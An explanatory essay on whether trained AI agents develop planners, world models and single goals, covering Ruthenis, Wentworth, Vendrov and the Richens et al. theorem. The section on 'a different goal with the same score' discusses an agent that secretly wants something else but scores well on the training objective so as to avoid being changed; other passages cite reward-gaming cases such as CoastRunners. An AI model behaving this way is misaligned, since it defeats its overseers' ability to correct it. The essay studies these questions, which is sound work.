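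Computers can relax a planning problem automatically. Geffner's *Heuristics, Planning and Cognition* describes a standard format for planning problems, with separate entries for the relevant facts, the available actions, the starting situation and the goal. Each action has a list of what must be true beforehand, what it makes true and what it makes false. In Geffner's example, an agent at location 3 has to do one task at location 1 and another at location 2. The plan is to go to location 1, do the task there, then go to location 2 and do the other. To give the agent a different job, you only change the goal entry.

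Modern planners often relax such problems by ignoring what actions make false. Suppose the agent in Geffner's example also has to finish at location 3. The real plan now takes five actions, because the agent has to go back. In the relaxed problem, leaving location 3 doesn't stop the agent from being there, so four actions are enough. This estimate of four is slightly too low but still useful, and producing it requires no knowledge of errands. Geffner says planners like this are less efficient than programs built for one kind of problem, but often need almost no search. He compares their estimates to the intuitions and feelings that guide people.

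A planner can also reuse heuristics, because they tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. If you are very busy, finding a free slot is a good first step in planning a meeting, a workout or a trip to the cinema. Knowing that D1 is the only way across the maze helps with any goal on the other side. Wentworth's explanation is that the same constraints, such as walls, money and the laws of physics, apply whatever you are trying to do.

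Some heuristics work well for some goals but not others. Torralba and Croitoru, in *AI Planning*, consider someone who wants to get from central Africa to Patagonia and has no boat that can cross an ocean. A heuristic based on straight-line distance would send them to the African coast, when they should be going through Asia and North America. The same heuristic would work well if they were going somewhere along a direct road. Other heuristics are made for one goal, such as a chess program's method of estimating which positions are winning, which wouldn't be much use if the goal were to keep as many pawns as possible. You could still change the program's goal, but it would probably plan less well.

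### Planning in a model of the world

Thane Ruthenis gives a more formal definition in *Value Formation*. The planner is a function that takes in a world model and target values for some of the variables in it, and returns the actions that bring those variables as close as possible to their targets. In simplified notation:

Plan(M, G) = the actions a that minimise |M(a) − G|

Here M is the world model, G is the set of target values, and M(a) is what the model predicts those variables will be if the agent does a. In the maze, the only variable is the agent's position and the target is E2.

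The agent chooses the best plan according to its model of the world, so the plan can fail if the model is wrong. Suppose that the wall at D2 is made of glass and the agent's map shows an open cell there. A* returns the plan "right, right, right", which is the best plan according to the map, and the agent walks into the glass on its second move. Its goal and search are both sound, but someone watching it push against the glass might easily conclude that it had a strange goal or no goal at all.

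The model also limits the planner to goals about things the model represents. Ruthenis points out that people in the Stone Age had no concept of genes, so evolution couldn't have given them the explicit goal of spreading their genes. They could only aim at things they had concepts of, such as food and children.

Alex Turner dislikes the word "minimise" here, because if you want an ice cream in three hours, you don't look for the plan that makes getting one as certain as possible. That plan might involve spending all your money on sending friends to different shops. Ruthenis answers that the problem given to the planner includes how much time to spend thinking and how hard to optimise. For an ice cream, you would spend very little time thinking and rely on plans you already have. If so, the input to a planner includes both an outcome and how much that outcome matters compared with everything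 else.

### What a planner needs from its goal

A planner can't start without a goal. If the maze had no goal, A* couldn't calculate h for any cell, so it couldn't choose where to look. The goal also has to be in a form that the planner can read and use. So an agent that plans this way has an explicit goal at least while it is planning.

But the goal doesn't have to be final, permanent, or the agent's only one. A* would return the same plan whether the agent wants to be in E2 for its own sake, because there is cheese there, or because someone typed in "E2". Once it has returned the plan, it can discard E2 and plan a route to A3, so the agent can use the same planner for different goals at different times.

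In *Value Formation*, Ruthenis suggests that learned heuristics can give the planner its goal, as when pain makes you think only about how to stop it. They can also interfere with the planning, as when fear of something makes you avoid plans that involve it, or override the result, as when you stagger back from a threat. Ruthenis expects agents to have many objectives until they merge them.

Because the goal is an input, someone else might be able to set it. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth proposes finding an AI's internal concept of what we want it to aim for, finding its planning process, and making that concept the goal of the process. This would change only the current top-level goal, and the planner would still choose its own subgoals. It would also replace whatever had been choosing the top-level goal before. For example, when Benito finished shipping the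 books, a fixed final goal or an email from his boss could have determined that he would work on the April Fools' jokes next.

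## Does adapting to new environments require planning?

Most neural networks have no planning algorithm, such as A*, written into them by programmers. If a trained agent plans, it does so because training happened to produce a planner rather than something else that scored just as well. An agent that only ever acts in one maze can manage with a table of moves. People usually expect planning when an agent has to cope with many environments, including new ones, because it seems unlikely to have all the right moves stored already.

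### Why stored heuristics might run out

Thane Ruthenis's *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* accepts that working out consequences is slow, that simple rules suited to an environment often do just as well, and that a calculator can do arithmetic without planning. Its argument for planning concerns an agent that is moved between many complex environments during training and sometimes placed in an entirely new one.

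The argument's first premise is that no set of heuristics could cover so much variety. "Back away from enemies" works in many games, but not in one where you win by touching them. Training could add a rule for this exception, but the next game would have other exceptions. In a new environment, the agent might have no rule, or one that applies at the wrong time.

The second premise is that memory is limited. Tables of moves for a thousand open 30-by-30-cell mazes would need about 809 million entries. A planner needs only a 900-cell map of each maze and one search program for all of them, and it can map a new maze when it enters one. Ruthenis infers that an agent in sufficiently varied surroundings needs a mechanism that makes new heuristics while it is running, and suggests that this is more or less what general intelligence is.

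An agent could need general-purpose planning without training ever producing it, so the argument also requires a premise about training. John Wentworth's premise is that training favours compact solutions. Modern networks have a huge number of parameters, the adjustable values that determine what a network does. If a solution depends on only a few of them, the rest can vary without affecting it. More of the network's possible settings then implement that solution, so training is more likely to find one.

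If a tiny network has 100 on-off parameters and a planner needs 40 of them in particular positions, 2^60 settings of the network implement the planner. If a collection of heuristics that does the same job needs 50, only 2^50 settings implement it, so a random setting is 1,024 times as likely to produce the planner as the heuristics. Wentworth expects training to favor the planner too, although training doesn't choose settings at random. A network can also save parameters by using one retargetable planner for all its subproblems.

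In *Convergence Towards World-Models*, Ruthenis describes how a planner might develop. An agent starts by trying more or less random rules for how to act on what it observes. Feedback strengthens the useful rules. This builds some information about the environment into the agent, because a rule is useful only if its action affects the score. Such rules work best when the outcome that matters is close by, as when you flick a switch to light a room. To get ripe tomatoes in August, you have to act in spring, and the right action depends on the soil, the weather and the slugs in between. The further off an outcome is, the more of the world the agent has to take into account, so it helps to have a world model that covers things the agent can't directly observe.

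A heuristic could use this world model only to look up an answer in a table, or it could search the model for actions that would bring about a particular result. Ruthenis calls this search a planning loop. A planning loop might belong to a single heuristic and deal only with chess, for example. But if the loop can search the whole world model, other heuristics can share it, which takes less memory than giving each its own.

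This wouldn't necessarily put the planner in charge. A critic who commented on *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* agreed that a capable agent needs to make new heuristics, but saw no reason why this ability should govern everything else. A heuristic such as "if this place is strange, think about how to get back to somewhere familiar" could call on the heuristic-maker briefly, store the results and carry on as before. Ruthenis is undecided about the structure and expects something more convoluted than either picture. (The two disagree more sharply about whether training would aim the heuristic-maker at R.)

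It is also unclear how varied environments must be before an agent can't rely on heuristics alone. Every network has limited memory, but a large one can store a vast number of heuristics, and Ruthenis doesn't estimate how much variety would exceed that capacity.

### What searching costs

In *inner search processes are not compute efficient*, Ivan Vendrov objects to the premise about compactness. He uses "search" to mean evaluating a number of candidates and returning the best, which A* does and a thermostat doesn't. A program that searches can be very short, but short programs can take a very long time to run. An extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list until it is in order and needs about 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten items.

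Human programmers often prefer short programs because their own time is worth much more than the computer's. Vendrov argues that gradient descent, which trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its parameters to improve its score, instead favors the parameters that give the best results within the computational limits set by the network's design. Vendrov's example is a limit of 50 sequential steps, with 100 million multiplications and additions per step and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Any computation the network uses to compare candidates is unavailable for better learned rules. A messy bundle of heuristics might therefore perform better, even if it would take far longer to describe.

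*Searching for Search*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, compares memorising a book of chess openings with running a much shorter program that finds them by looking ahead. The program saves space but takes more computation to run. The post describes two further difficulties for search in transformers. Information moves through a transformer's layers in one direction, so the model can take only a limited number of steps in sequence before making a prediction. And because the layers don't share parameters, training has to build a routine ten times for a search to use it ten times in a row, which loses much of the saving in space.

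The limit on steps applies only to a single prediction, though. A transformer that writes out its steps, like the ones that Lehnert and colleagues trained on A*, can continue from what it has already written. Language-model agents that reason at length before acting do the same. A longer search still takes more computation, but the number of layers no longer limits its length.

Vendrov also allows for exceptions, and one is close to the situation Ruthenis has in mind. Randomised mazes have few regularities to exploit, so learned rules save little computation and training may well produce an agent that searches. Another exception is that gradient descent might produce an agent that works like a thermostat, representing a goal without searching.

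Human planning is weak evidence that adapting to new environments requires planning. Evolution favours short instructions for building a brain because they have to fit into a genome. Gradient descent doesn't currently seem to have a similar limit, although Vendrov thinks future training methods might.

Wentworth replied that planners can use heuristics that work for many goals, and can apply the same planning process to subproblems. The two are partly arguing about different things. Vendrov's objection is strongest against an agent that compares thousands of candidates, and weaker against one like Wentworth's grocery shopper, who rules out most possible trips by checking a calendar.

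### Planning in large steps

Ruthenis argues that an agent can reduce the effort of planning by planning at a high level and leaving the details to habit. If you decide to make coffee as part of some larger plan, you don't have to plan each muscle movement.

If making breakfast takes 1,000 small movements, with four possibilities for each, there are 4^1000 possible sequences, a number with more than 600 digits. But anything you can do reliably without thinking, such as filling the kettle, becomes a single move in the plan. If you have 20 such habits and breakfast takes five of them in the right order, there are 20^5, or 3.2 million, sequences, and you can rule out most of those by noticing, for example, that the water has to boil before you pour it.

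This makes planning much easier, but it leaves many decisions to habit. The planner can choose only from the habits available to it, and once it has chosen "make coffee", the way you usually make coffee determines the rest. In a familiar kitchen you may not need to plan breakfast at all. So the difficulty of searching doesn't rule out planning, but it suggests that an efficient agent would plan sparingly.

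### What an agent's choices reveal

These arguments are all about what training is likely to produce. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent, however it was trained, must have learned a world model if it can reach a wide enough range of goals that take several steps. This conflicts with the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 proposal that intelligent agents could do without internal models. Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so an agent could simply look, act and look again.

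The agent in the theorem is a goal-conditioned policy, meaning any rule that takes in a goal and the history so far and returns an action. It could be a planner, a neural network or a table. The environment has a finite number of states. The agent always observes its current state and can eventually get from any state to any other. The transition probability P is the chance that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state, and it never changes. A world model is an estimate of these probabilities with limited error.

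Two numbers describe how capable the agent is:

- The goal depth, n, is the largest number of subgoals in the goals it can handle. "Go to the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher" has a depth of 2.
- The failure rate, δ (delta), limits how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent succeeds at least 60% of the time.

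Some goals can also be achieved in more than one way. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that has to either repair a machine or alert an engineer. It should look for an engineer if the repair is difficult and attempt the repair if engineers are hard to find. Its choice therefore reveals something about how likely each option is to succeed.

The proof uses either-or goals to measure P. Suppose a door's stiff handle works 70% of the time, and you want to find out whether a robot knows this. You tell the robot to place a bet and then try the handle ten times. It raises its left arm to bet that the door will open at most k times, or its right arm to bet that the door will open more than k times. It can't improve its odds after betting, so it should choose the bet it is more likely to win.

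| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | right arm |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | right arm |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | left arm |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | left arm |

As you increase k, a perfect robot switches from its right arm to its left at k = 7, so you estimate P as 7/10. You get this estimate without looking inside the robot or counting how often the door opens. If you estimate P this way for every action and outcome, you get a complete world model.

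A less capable robot might switch in the wrong place, but its failure rate, δ, limits how far off it can be. If δ is 0.1, each bet has to be at least 90% as good as the best one, so the robot must still switch at 7. If δ is 0.5, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8.

Longer goals give a more accurate estimate. Each attempt adds two subgoals (trying the handle and getting a particular result), and the first move adds one more, so ten attempts make a goal of depth 21. The theorem guarantees that

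error in the estimate of P ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a perfect agent with δ = 0, a probability of P = 0.5 and a depth of n = 51, the error is at most √(0.5/50) = 0.1. At n = 201 the bound is √(0.5/200) = 0.05, so making goals about four times as deep halves it. Even an agent that often fails needs a good model if its goals are deep enough. With δ = 0.75 and n = 201, the error is again at most 0.1.

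The agent may still know very little about rare events. If the handle works only 1% of the time, the error bound for a perfect agent at n = 51 is about 0.02, twice the probability, so the agent could treat the door as permanently locked.

The guarantee also fails for an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action. Richens and colleagues prove that even an agent that is perfect at such goals may reveal nothing about any particular transition probability. For example, if you get one try at one of two doors, you only need to know which handle works more often. You would choose the same door whether the handles worked 90% and 80% of the time or 9% and 8%, so someone who saw only your choice couldn't put any limit on how often either handle works.

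### Trying it out

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of this method in an artificial environment with 20 states, 5 actions and randomly generated odds. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random moves, then tried to recover the odds from the agents' bets alone. With goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for the least experienced agents and 0.034 for the most experienced.

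For the most experienced agents, increasing goal depth from 10 to 50 cut the average error from 0.066 to 0.034, but increasing it further to 600 only reduced the error to 0.031. The remaining error was presumably mostly in the agents' own beliefs about the odds.

All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still worked because their average failure rate was fairly low. This is encouraging, since real agents are often good at most tasks of some kind and hopeless at a few. But the agents in this experiment learned an explicit world model and used it to decide how to bet. The experiment shows that the method can recover a world model from an agent that has one, but doesn't test whether an agent designed without one would develop one.

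### Random choices and hidden states

The original theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random and can always see the true state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

Random choices make it harder to infer what an agent knows. A robot that tossed a coin to choose which arm to raise would win half of its bets without knowing anything about the door. The best possible robot wins at most all of its bets, so the coin-tosser always does at least half as well. Cifuentes therefore requires the failure rate to be below one half. The guarantee is also weaker than in the original theorem. For a perfect agent with P = 0.5 and goals of depth 201, the error can be up to about 0.07 instead of 0.05.

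Cifuentes also shows that much simpler bets are enough for an agent that doesn't choose at random. You could ask the robot to choose between opening the door several times in a row and failing to open it once. If the handle works 70% of the time, the chance of a single failure is 30%, while the chance of three openings in a row is 34% and of four in a row is 24%. So a perfect robot prefers three openings to one failure, but one failure to four openings. Those two choices show that P is between about 0.68 and 0.72.

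Oddly, the result about hidden states holds even if every place looks the same to the robot, because the goals still refer to the true states. After placing its bet, the robot can wander at random until it has tried the handle often enough, and it may win without ever finding out. It only needs to know which bet has better odds. Cifuentes points out that the result might fail if the robot had to hurry. It can also fail if goals refer to what the robot observes, since a robot to which everything looks the same then doesn't need to know what is really there.

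*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) deals with hidden states by using bets about what the agent will observe after a given series of actions, and it requires only that the agent have a low average failure rate. For example, if one bet has a 75% chance of winning and the other has 25%, an agent that always chose the worse one would do a third as well as it could. An agent that falls short of the best possible result by only 10% on average in bets like this chooses the worse one no more than 15% of the time.

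An agent sometimes has to remember things to make good predictions. For example, the third and fourth floors of a hotel might look identical, except that only the third has an ice machine round the corner. To predict well whether it will find ice, a robot has to keep track of which floor it is on. If none of its tasks depends on the floor, it can forget which one it is on. Nayebi concludes that doing well at a set of tasks forces an agent to represent only what those tasks test. An agent could therefore be very good at a wide range of tasks and still have large gaps in its world model.

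### Having a world model without planning

Someone might be able to recover a world model from an agent's choices even if the agent never consults one. For example, you could reconstruct much of a country's road map from a book that lists the best driving route between every two towns. But a driver who follows the book doesn't need to look at a map or work out a route.

An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would also satisfy the theorem. The table would contain the information needed to predict what each action does, but an agent using it would only look up its next move. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this. They prove that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

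There are also less far-fetched ways for an agent to use knowledge of the world without planning when it acts. Zhu (2026) explains in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that an agent can use a world model to generate simulated experience, then improve its policy by practising on that experience. The agent could then act on what it had learned without looking ahead. A policy can also learn relevant facts about how the environment works without a separate world model.

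Moving to a new environment is harder than pursuing a new goal in a familiar one. The theorem covers only new goals, but an earlier result by Richens and Everitt (2024) covers changes to the environment. Together, the two results imply that coping with enough such changes requires more knowledge. Suppose a fire alarm and a sprinkler always go off together. An agent can plan around this without knowing whether one triggers the other. But if someone disconnects the alarm, the agent needs to know whether the sprinkler will still work.

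An agent that meets new environments also has to learn how each one works, and it can't have a table made specially for an environment nobody has seen. So it's much more plausible that the agent works out at least some consequences as it goes along. But that conclusion relies on the argument about limited memory, and the theorem doesn't prove it.

The theorem also assumes that someone else supplies the goals. Richens and colleagues infer the agent's world model from the goal it is given and what it does. You can learn from the robot's bets how often it expects the door to open, but not whether it would try the handle without being asked.

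## Does training give a planner one goal of its own?

A planner needs a goal, which often has to come from inside the agent because nobody is there to provide one. In *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, Thane Ruthenis argues that varied enough training will leave the agent with a single goal, R, the objective that training uses to score it. By the end of a long discussion in the replies, Ruthenis was defending a narrower claim.

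### From varied training to a single goal

Ruthenis describes training as a search for minds that need no further correction. The whole argument depends on this description, because Ruthenis claims only that this kind of training pushes intelligent beings towards a single goal, not that they naturally have one.

In the first step, Ruthenis expects any proxy, or stand-in, for R to fail somewhere if the environments vary enough. A collection of habits can add up to a good proxy. In a boat race, for example, "steer towards the flags" might work well as a proxy for winning, but eventually the agent will enter a race where the flags mark rocks, score badly and get corrected. The only agent that never needs such a correction is one that represents R explicitly and works out what R requires in each new environment.

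The second step is about scarcity. Suppose an agent wants to win races but also likes sailing in circles, which uses 10 of its 100 litres of fuel. It can still win a race that takes 80 litres, so training has nothing to correct. But in a race that takes 95, it runs out of fuel, and training weakens its liking for circles. The agent can't know in advance which races will be this tight, so Ruthenis thinks the safest design always saves everything for R. Training would remove each competing goal at a rate that depends on how much that goal distracts the agent. It would also instil a drive to grab any resource that might help.

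The second step has a gap, because an agent could learn to set aside its other goals only when resources are short, just as someone who is late for a train skips lunch but still likes it. This strategy wouldn't help an agent that had wasted its fuel before it found out how long the race was. But that agent could learn to keep a reserve, which would also be useful for sailing in circles.

Real training is messier than this, so Ruthenis expects the agent's goal to be a proxy for R. Ruthenis claims that the proxy gets closer to R as variety increases, and that an ideal process with complete variety and no remaining errors would produce R exactly.

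Ruthenis adds in the replies that pursuing R doesn't mean wanting the reward signal. If a simulated mouse gets rewards for reaching cheese, ideal training would make it care about cheese. It would then look for cheese even in a labyrinth with strange geometry and unfamiliar cheese.

### What variety did in CoinRun

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* also tested the effect of varying the coin's position in CoinRun, the platform game whose agent learned to run to the end of the level instead of going for the coin. The coin was worth 10 points and nothing else scored. The experimenters trained a series of agents, each with the coin placed randomly in a different share of the training levels. The larger that share was, the less often the agent missed the coin in the tests.

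*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with slightly more varied coin positions. Agents that had seen coins only in the last fifth of a level went on to collect them anywhere in it. This supports Ruthenis's claim that variety brings an agent's goal closer to R. But the experimenters already knew that the agent was confusing the coin with the end of the level, so they knew what to vary. In a more complicated environment, they might not know which proxy to rule out.

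The goal an agent learns depends on more than the variety of the rewarded levels. In *CoinRun* (2023), agents trained on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end. A standard agent again learned the wrong goal. Another agent, trained on the same kind of rewarded levels, learned to go for the coin. It used a different algorithm, called ACE, and kept learning in the test levels without any information about rewards there.

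More recent experiments suggest that variety has to be fairly common to have an effect. The first step of Ruthenis's argument relies on a proxy failing in at least one environment, but one may not be enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments with corner-seeking mice showed that if a proxy fails only rarely, training that stops slightly short of the best score can leave it uncorrected.

Brown and Young's maze agents kept old preferences through a second stage of training, which is relevant to the second step. Those preferences may have interfered very little with the agents' performance, and Ruthenis expects training to remove a goal more slowly the less it interferes. But if so, an agent could keep any number of goals that barely interfere for a long time.

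### A different goal with the same score

In *All of cfoster0's Comments + Replies*, the pseudonymous forum user cfoster0 thinks Ruthenis's argument can't establish what an agent would want, even if it does turn out to be a wrapper-mind. A clever enough agent that wants X instead of R could realise that scoring badly on R will get it changed. It could then work out what R is and score as well as an agent that wants R. Training depends only on the scores, so it can't distinguish the two agents.

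Ruthenis answers that an agent like this has more or less turned itself into one that pursues R. It would stop pretending only in situations unlike those it met in training, and more varied training leaves fewer such situations. cfoster0 replies that the agent still wants X and will do whatever it can to get it. An accountant who would rather write novels may do the accounts perfectly well, but would probably stop if one of the novels sold. cfoster0 adds that there is practically no limit to the situations an agent could meet, and training covers a tiny part of them. To cover the ones that matter, the designers would have to predict where a clever agent might steer events.

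The two also disagree about what an agent does with information about R. Each new training environment gives the agent a bit more of this information, and Ruthenis assumes that it gradually shapes the agent's goals. cfoster0 points out that it might only improve the agent's world model. An agent could know R's exact code without wanting R, and use this knowledge to avoid being corrected.

cfoster0 also suspects that the argument is circular. If someone trained a very capable agent that didn't pursue R, Ruthenis could always say that the environments weren't diverse enough or that training hadn't selected hard enough. But if "hard enough" just means "until the agent pursues R", the claim is true by definition and predicts nothing.

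Ruthenis responds with a better definition, which counts an environment as diverse enough if the heuristics for dealing with all of it wouldn't fit into the agent's memory. This definition isn't circular, because you could check whether an environment meets it without knowing what the agent wants. But it repeats the memory argument for planning, which shows only that the agent needs a way of making new heuristics, not that these heuristics must serve R.

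Another commenter asks why a collection of shards couldn't satisfy training just as well. If each shard produces the right behaviour in its own context, and together they score perfectly in every training environment, training has nothing left to correct. For example, a network might learn to move right whenever it detects a circle, because this scores well, without representing the scoring rule. Ruthenis answers that shards this successful would behave just like an R-pursuer. If they did any worse, and a series of small improvements led from them to an R-pursuer, training would make those improvements. It is hard to say in the abstract whether such a series exists, and the answer depends partly on what the agent does during training.

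### What the agent never tries

In reinforcement learning, an agent gets feedback only on what it does, so its habits affect what it can learn next. A commenter illustrates this with the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Early in training, the boat happens to circle in a lagoon and scores points, which makes it more likely to circle again. It then rarely reaches the finish line, so training has few finishes to reinforce.

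Ruthenis notes that the game gave points for hitting certain objects, not for winning. R therefore rewarded what the boat was doing, even though the designers presumably wanted it to race. So the boat is a poor example of an agent ignoring R, but it does show how an early accident can narrow what an agent experiences later.

The same commenter gives a cleaner example from chess, although nobody has run it as an experiment. MuZero, a program that plans with a learned model, has become good at chess. R then changes to give 1 point whenever MuZero sends its king out unprotected in front of enemy pawns, and 0 for everything else. MuZero has learned to keep its king safe, so it never reaches a position that scores. Planning doesn't help much, because MuZero mostly considers the kinds of moves it already favours. If it needed four unusual moves in a row and had a 1% chance of making each, it would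 succeed about once in 100 million attempts. Until then, every game scores 0, and MuZero has no way to learn that R has changed.

An agent can also miss a reward because it avoids the action that earns it. Another commenter imagines that R gives a lot of reward for taking drugs. An agent that refuses to try them scores lower than it could, but training never penalises the refusal because the agent never experiences the higher score. To rule this out, the agent would have to try every rewarding course of action repeatedly, which is a much stronger requirement than training in varied environments.

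*Reward is not the optimization target* contrasts real learning with value iteration, an algorithm that works backwards from rewarding states and gives a value to each state that could lead to them. If a rewarding drug were on the other side of the world, its value would eventually spread back to your current state, and the algorithm would direct you to go and get it. Real learning algorithms don't do this, and an AI that tried every action at least once would soon kill itself.

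Agents can even raise their scores by changing the situations they face. One of the thread's hypothetical chatbots learns from users' ratings and happens to give worse answers in Chinese. It could learn to steer conversations into English, which would improve its scores without bringing it any closer to caring about helping people in whatever language they prefer.

Ruthenis accepts that real agents don't explore everything, but thinks a very capable one would have to be curious, because inventing technology requires trying strange things and a curious agent would find rewards that a cautious one misses. The reply is that a capable agent also has to be selective, since most unusual actions are useless or disastrous. Curiosity might help MuZero find a new opening, but is less likely to make it give up its king.

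### Getting better at something training doesn't reward

Another answer from Ruthenis is that an agent might keep a stray goal but would never get good at pursuing it. Suppose CoastRunners rewarded only winning, and the boat always turned a circle before it raced. The boat would sometimes win, so training would reinforce the circle along with everything else it did. But turning the circle more skillfully would earn no extra reward. A smaller circle would help the boat finish sooner, so the circles might shrink until they disappeared. MuZero with its strange new reward wouldn't get better at anything.

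Ruthenis applies this to the planner itself. If the agent uses its planner to work out how to win and then wins, training strengthens both the planner and the habit of using it for that purpose, but training strengthens neither if the agent uses it to work out how to turn a better circle. After many races, the agent has an excellent general-purpose planner that it uses only for winning, or for something closely correlated with winning.

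One reply is that skills transfer. A planner that gets better at working out how to win a race should also get better at working out how to sail in circles. An agent that wants X can therefore get better at pursuing it through training only on R. This seems right, and such transfer is part of what makes a planner general-purpose. It doesn't explain how the agent came to want X, but the boat's early accident suggests one way.

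The other reply is that many agents learn between rewards. In temporal-difference learning, a common method in reinforcement learning, the agent estimates how much future reward to expect from each situation, and learns whenever an estimate turns out to be wrong:

error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, V is its estimate for a situation, and γ (gamma) is a number that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the boat moves from a place the agent rates at 2 to a lagoon it rates at 5, without scoring any points. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5. The agent's own high rating of the lagoon makes the error positive, so training strengthens whatever took the boat there.

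The agent still depends on R, because its estimates are predictions of reward. If the boat keeps visiting the lagoon and scoring nothing, its estimate for the lagoon will fall. But a mistaken estimate can last a long time if the agent seldom goes anywhere that would correct it.

An agent with a memory could also practise during a race and make its last circle better than its first, even if training adjusted its parameters only at the end. Ruthenis doubts that an agent would learn to practise things training doesn't reward, and expects its racing to improve faster anyway, because racing also improves from one race to the next. Ruthenis calls this a crux. If agents can quickly learn to improve by their own standards, Ruthenis would have to rethink how values form, and would probably move towards shard theory.

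Language-model agents now work out unfamiliar games while playing them, so they can learn within a single session. They can do this for whatever goal the game seems to have. That counts somewhat against Ruthenis, although it doesn't show that they would use this ability for goals of their own.

### Why people don't plan for genetic fitness

Evolution selects for genetic fitness, which is roughly how successfully an organism passes on its genes. It produced humans, who are very good general-purpose planners, but people generally don't spend their time planning how to spread their genes. This suggests that selection doesn't reliably make planners pursue whatever it selects for.

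cfoster0 imagines a mutation that made human planning always aim at fitness. Evolution might have favoured it, but there was probably no such mutation within reach. Instead, people can plan for almost anything, while evolution influences them indirectly through attractions to things like food, which used to go along with fitness. cfoster0 also thinks that human life now changes too quickly for genetic selection to keep up.

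Ruthenis objects that people were hunter-gatherers for most of their history, when evolution still had plenty of influence over them. An AI likewise wouldn't escape the influence of training all at once, so training would have time to redirect its planner towards R. But the hunter-gatherers seem to be better evidence against this objection than for it, because evolution had all that time and people's planning still isn't aimed at fitness.

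Another example from the thread illustrates the difference. Animals eat, rest, flee from predators and look after their young, all of which usually help to spread their genes. Suppose one animal learns it can clone itself. If its goal were to spread its genes, it would start cloning, but if it just wants things like food and safety, it would carry on as before.

So a process can spend a very long time selecting for one thing and still produce a planner that pursues many others. It's less clear that AI training would do the same. Genes only influence how a brain develops and learns, whereas gradient descent directly adjusts the parameters that do the planning. Stone Age people also had no concept of genes, while a language model's training data may include a lot about reward functions. The model could represent R, although, as cfoster0 says, that wouldn't make R its goal.

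### What puts the planner to work

Both sides think a very capable agent needs a mechanism for making new heuristics, and both expect the agent's goals to be correlated with R without matching it exactly. They still disagree about whether one fixed goal has to govern that mechanism or whether different motives can activate it in different contexts.

Ruthenis imagines training an agent on races that keep changing. One takes place in space, another requires the agent to design the fastest ship, and a third requires it to train the best pilot. These races have only winning in common. An agent that does well in a new kind of race must have an internal mechanism that produces a goal suited to that race. Ruthenis thinks this goal generator must contain a general representation of winning, or something close to it, and that everything the planner does then serves that goal.

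A commenter answers that once an agent knows it needs a fast ship, thinking about winning would only distract it from building one. The commenter thinks it makes more sense for the planner to accept any subgoal and for some other part of the agent to handle the overall aim. Ruthenis has no objection, as long as the agent arrived at the subgoal by working out what would help it win.

But the agent may not have arrived at its goal that way. Suppose it enters a new game in which everyone has a gun and is either red or blue. It has played games like this before, so it tries shooting the other team and checks whether that seems to help. It got this goal by recognising a situation, which is what shards do. With a fixed goal of winning, it would have known no more about how to play. If the way to win is to stand still for 30 seconds, an agent that cares only about winning would also have to discover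 that by trying things.

Ruthenis asks what difference it makes whether you call this a general representation of winning or a set of cues that reliably leads to winning. The cloning example suggests an answer. Suppose you tell the agent that a menu option will record a win without anyone playing. An agent that was shooting the other team in order to win should choose the option, but one that was shooting because that is what it does in games with red and blue teams might understand you and keep shooting. Choosing the option would be good evidence that the agent wants to win. Ignoring it would be weaker evidence that it doesn't, since an agent that wanted to win might still have learned not to cheat.

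Another commenter asked Ruthenis whether the point was just that diverse training is one effect, not necessarily the only one, pushing agents towards becoming wrapper-minds. Ruthenis replied, "Yes, absolutely." This weaker claim is much easier to defend than the claim that training would necessarily find an agent that pursues R, but it leaves open how strong the effect is. Training would have to tie the planner to one goal before the agent's own habits and choices took over its training, and the commenter who argued with Ruthenis longest wasn't sure which would happen first.

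## Can an agent turn its habits into explicit goals?

By the time an agent can plan, it already has many useful habits. It could work out what those habits are for and adopt those purposes as its goals, so training might not need to give it a goal. In *Value Formation*, Thane Ruthenis describes how this might happen.

The model begins with an agent whose heuristics together earn, say, half of the possible reward. Its environment is too complex for heuristics to do much better, and training has just given it a general-purpose planner.

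### Why training wouldn't just aim the planner at R

The agent's world model may not contain R. Even if it did, Ruthenis thinks making R the planner's goal would be a bad move, because the heuristics contain knowledge that the planner can't access.

Suppose a sailing agent has a habit of heading for shore when the sky turns a certain colour. The habit reflects a fact about storms, but that fact isn't in the agent's world model. If a planner with the goal of winning races took over completely, it would sail on, because the world model wouldn't predict a storm.

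Training improves an agent in small steps, and each step has to help more or less immediately. Cutting out the heuristics would lower the agent's score, so training wouldn't remove them. Building R into the planner could also take many steps, and the planner wouldn't help until the last one.

Ruthenis therefore expects training to leave the heuristics in control of the planner. The agent would then plan for explicit goals, but its heuristics would set those goals and could also bias the planner's search or override its recommendations. For example, a heuristic for spotting ambushes might once have checked a few likely hiding places. With a planner, it can trigger a general search for places where a predator could hide, which gives a much better answer.

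### Working out what a habit is for

Training can favour heuristics that share one world model, because pooling what they have learned improves the agent's predictions. It can also favour heuristics that signal how strongly they support an action, because this helps the agent settle conflicts between them. But there is no similar reason for their inner workings to be readable to the planner, so the planner on the boat gets only a strong hunch about going ashore, without the reasons behind it.

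Training could rewrite every heuristic in a form the planner can read, but this would take many small steps for each one. Ruthenis thinks it would probably be quicker to make the planner better at studying the heuristics. The planner can track when a heuristic becomes active, which others it conflicts with and what happens when the agent follows it. It can also imagine situations and see which heuristics become active. The camper who worked out why noises in a forest at night were alarming did something like this.

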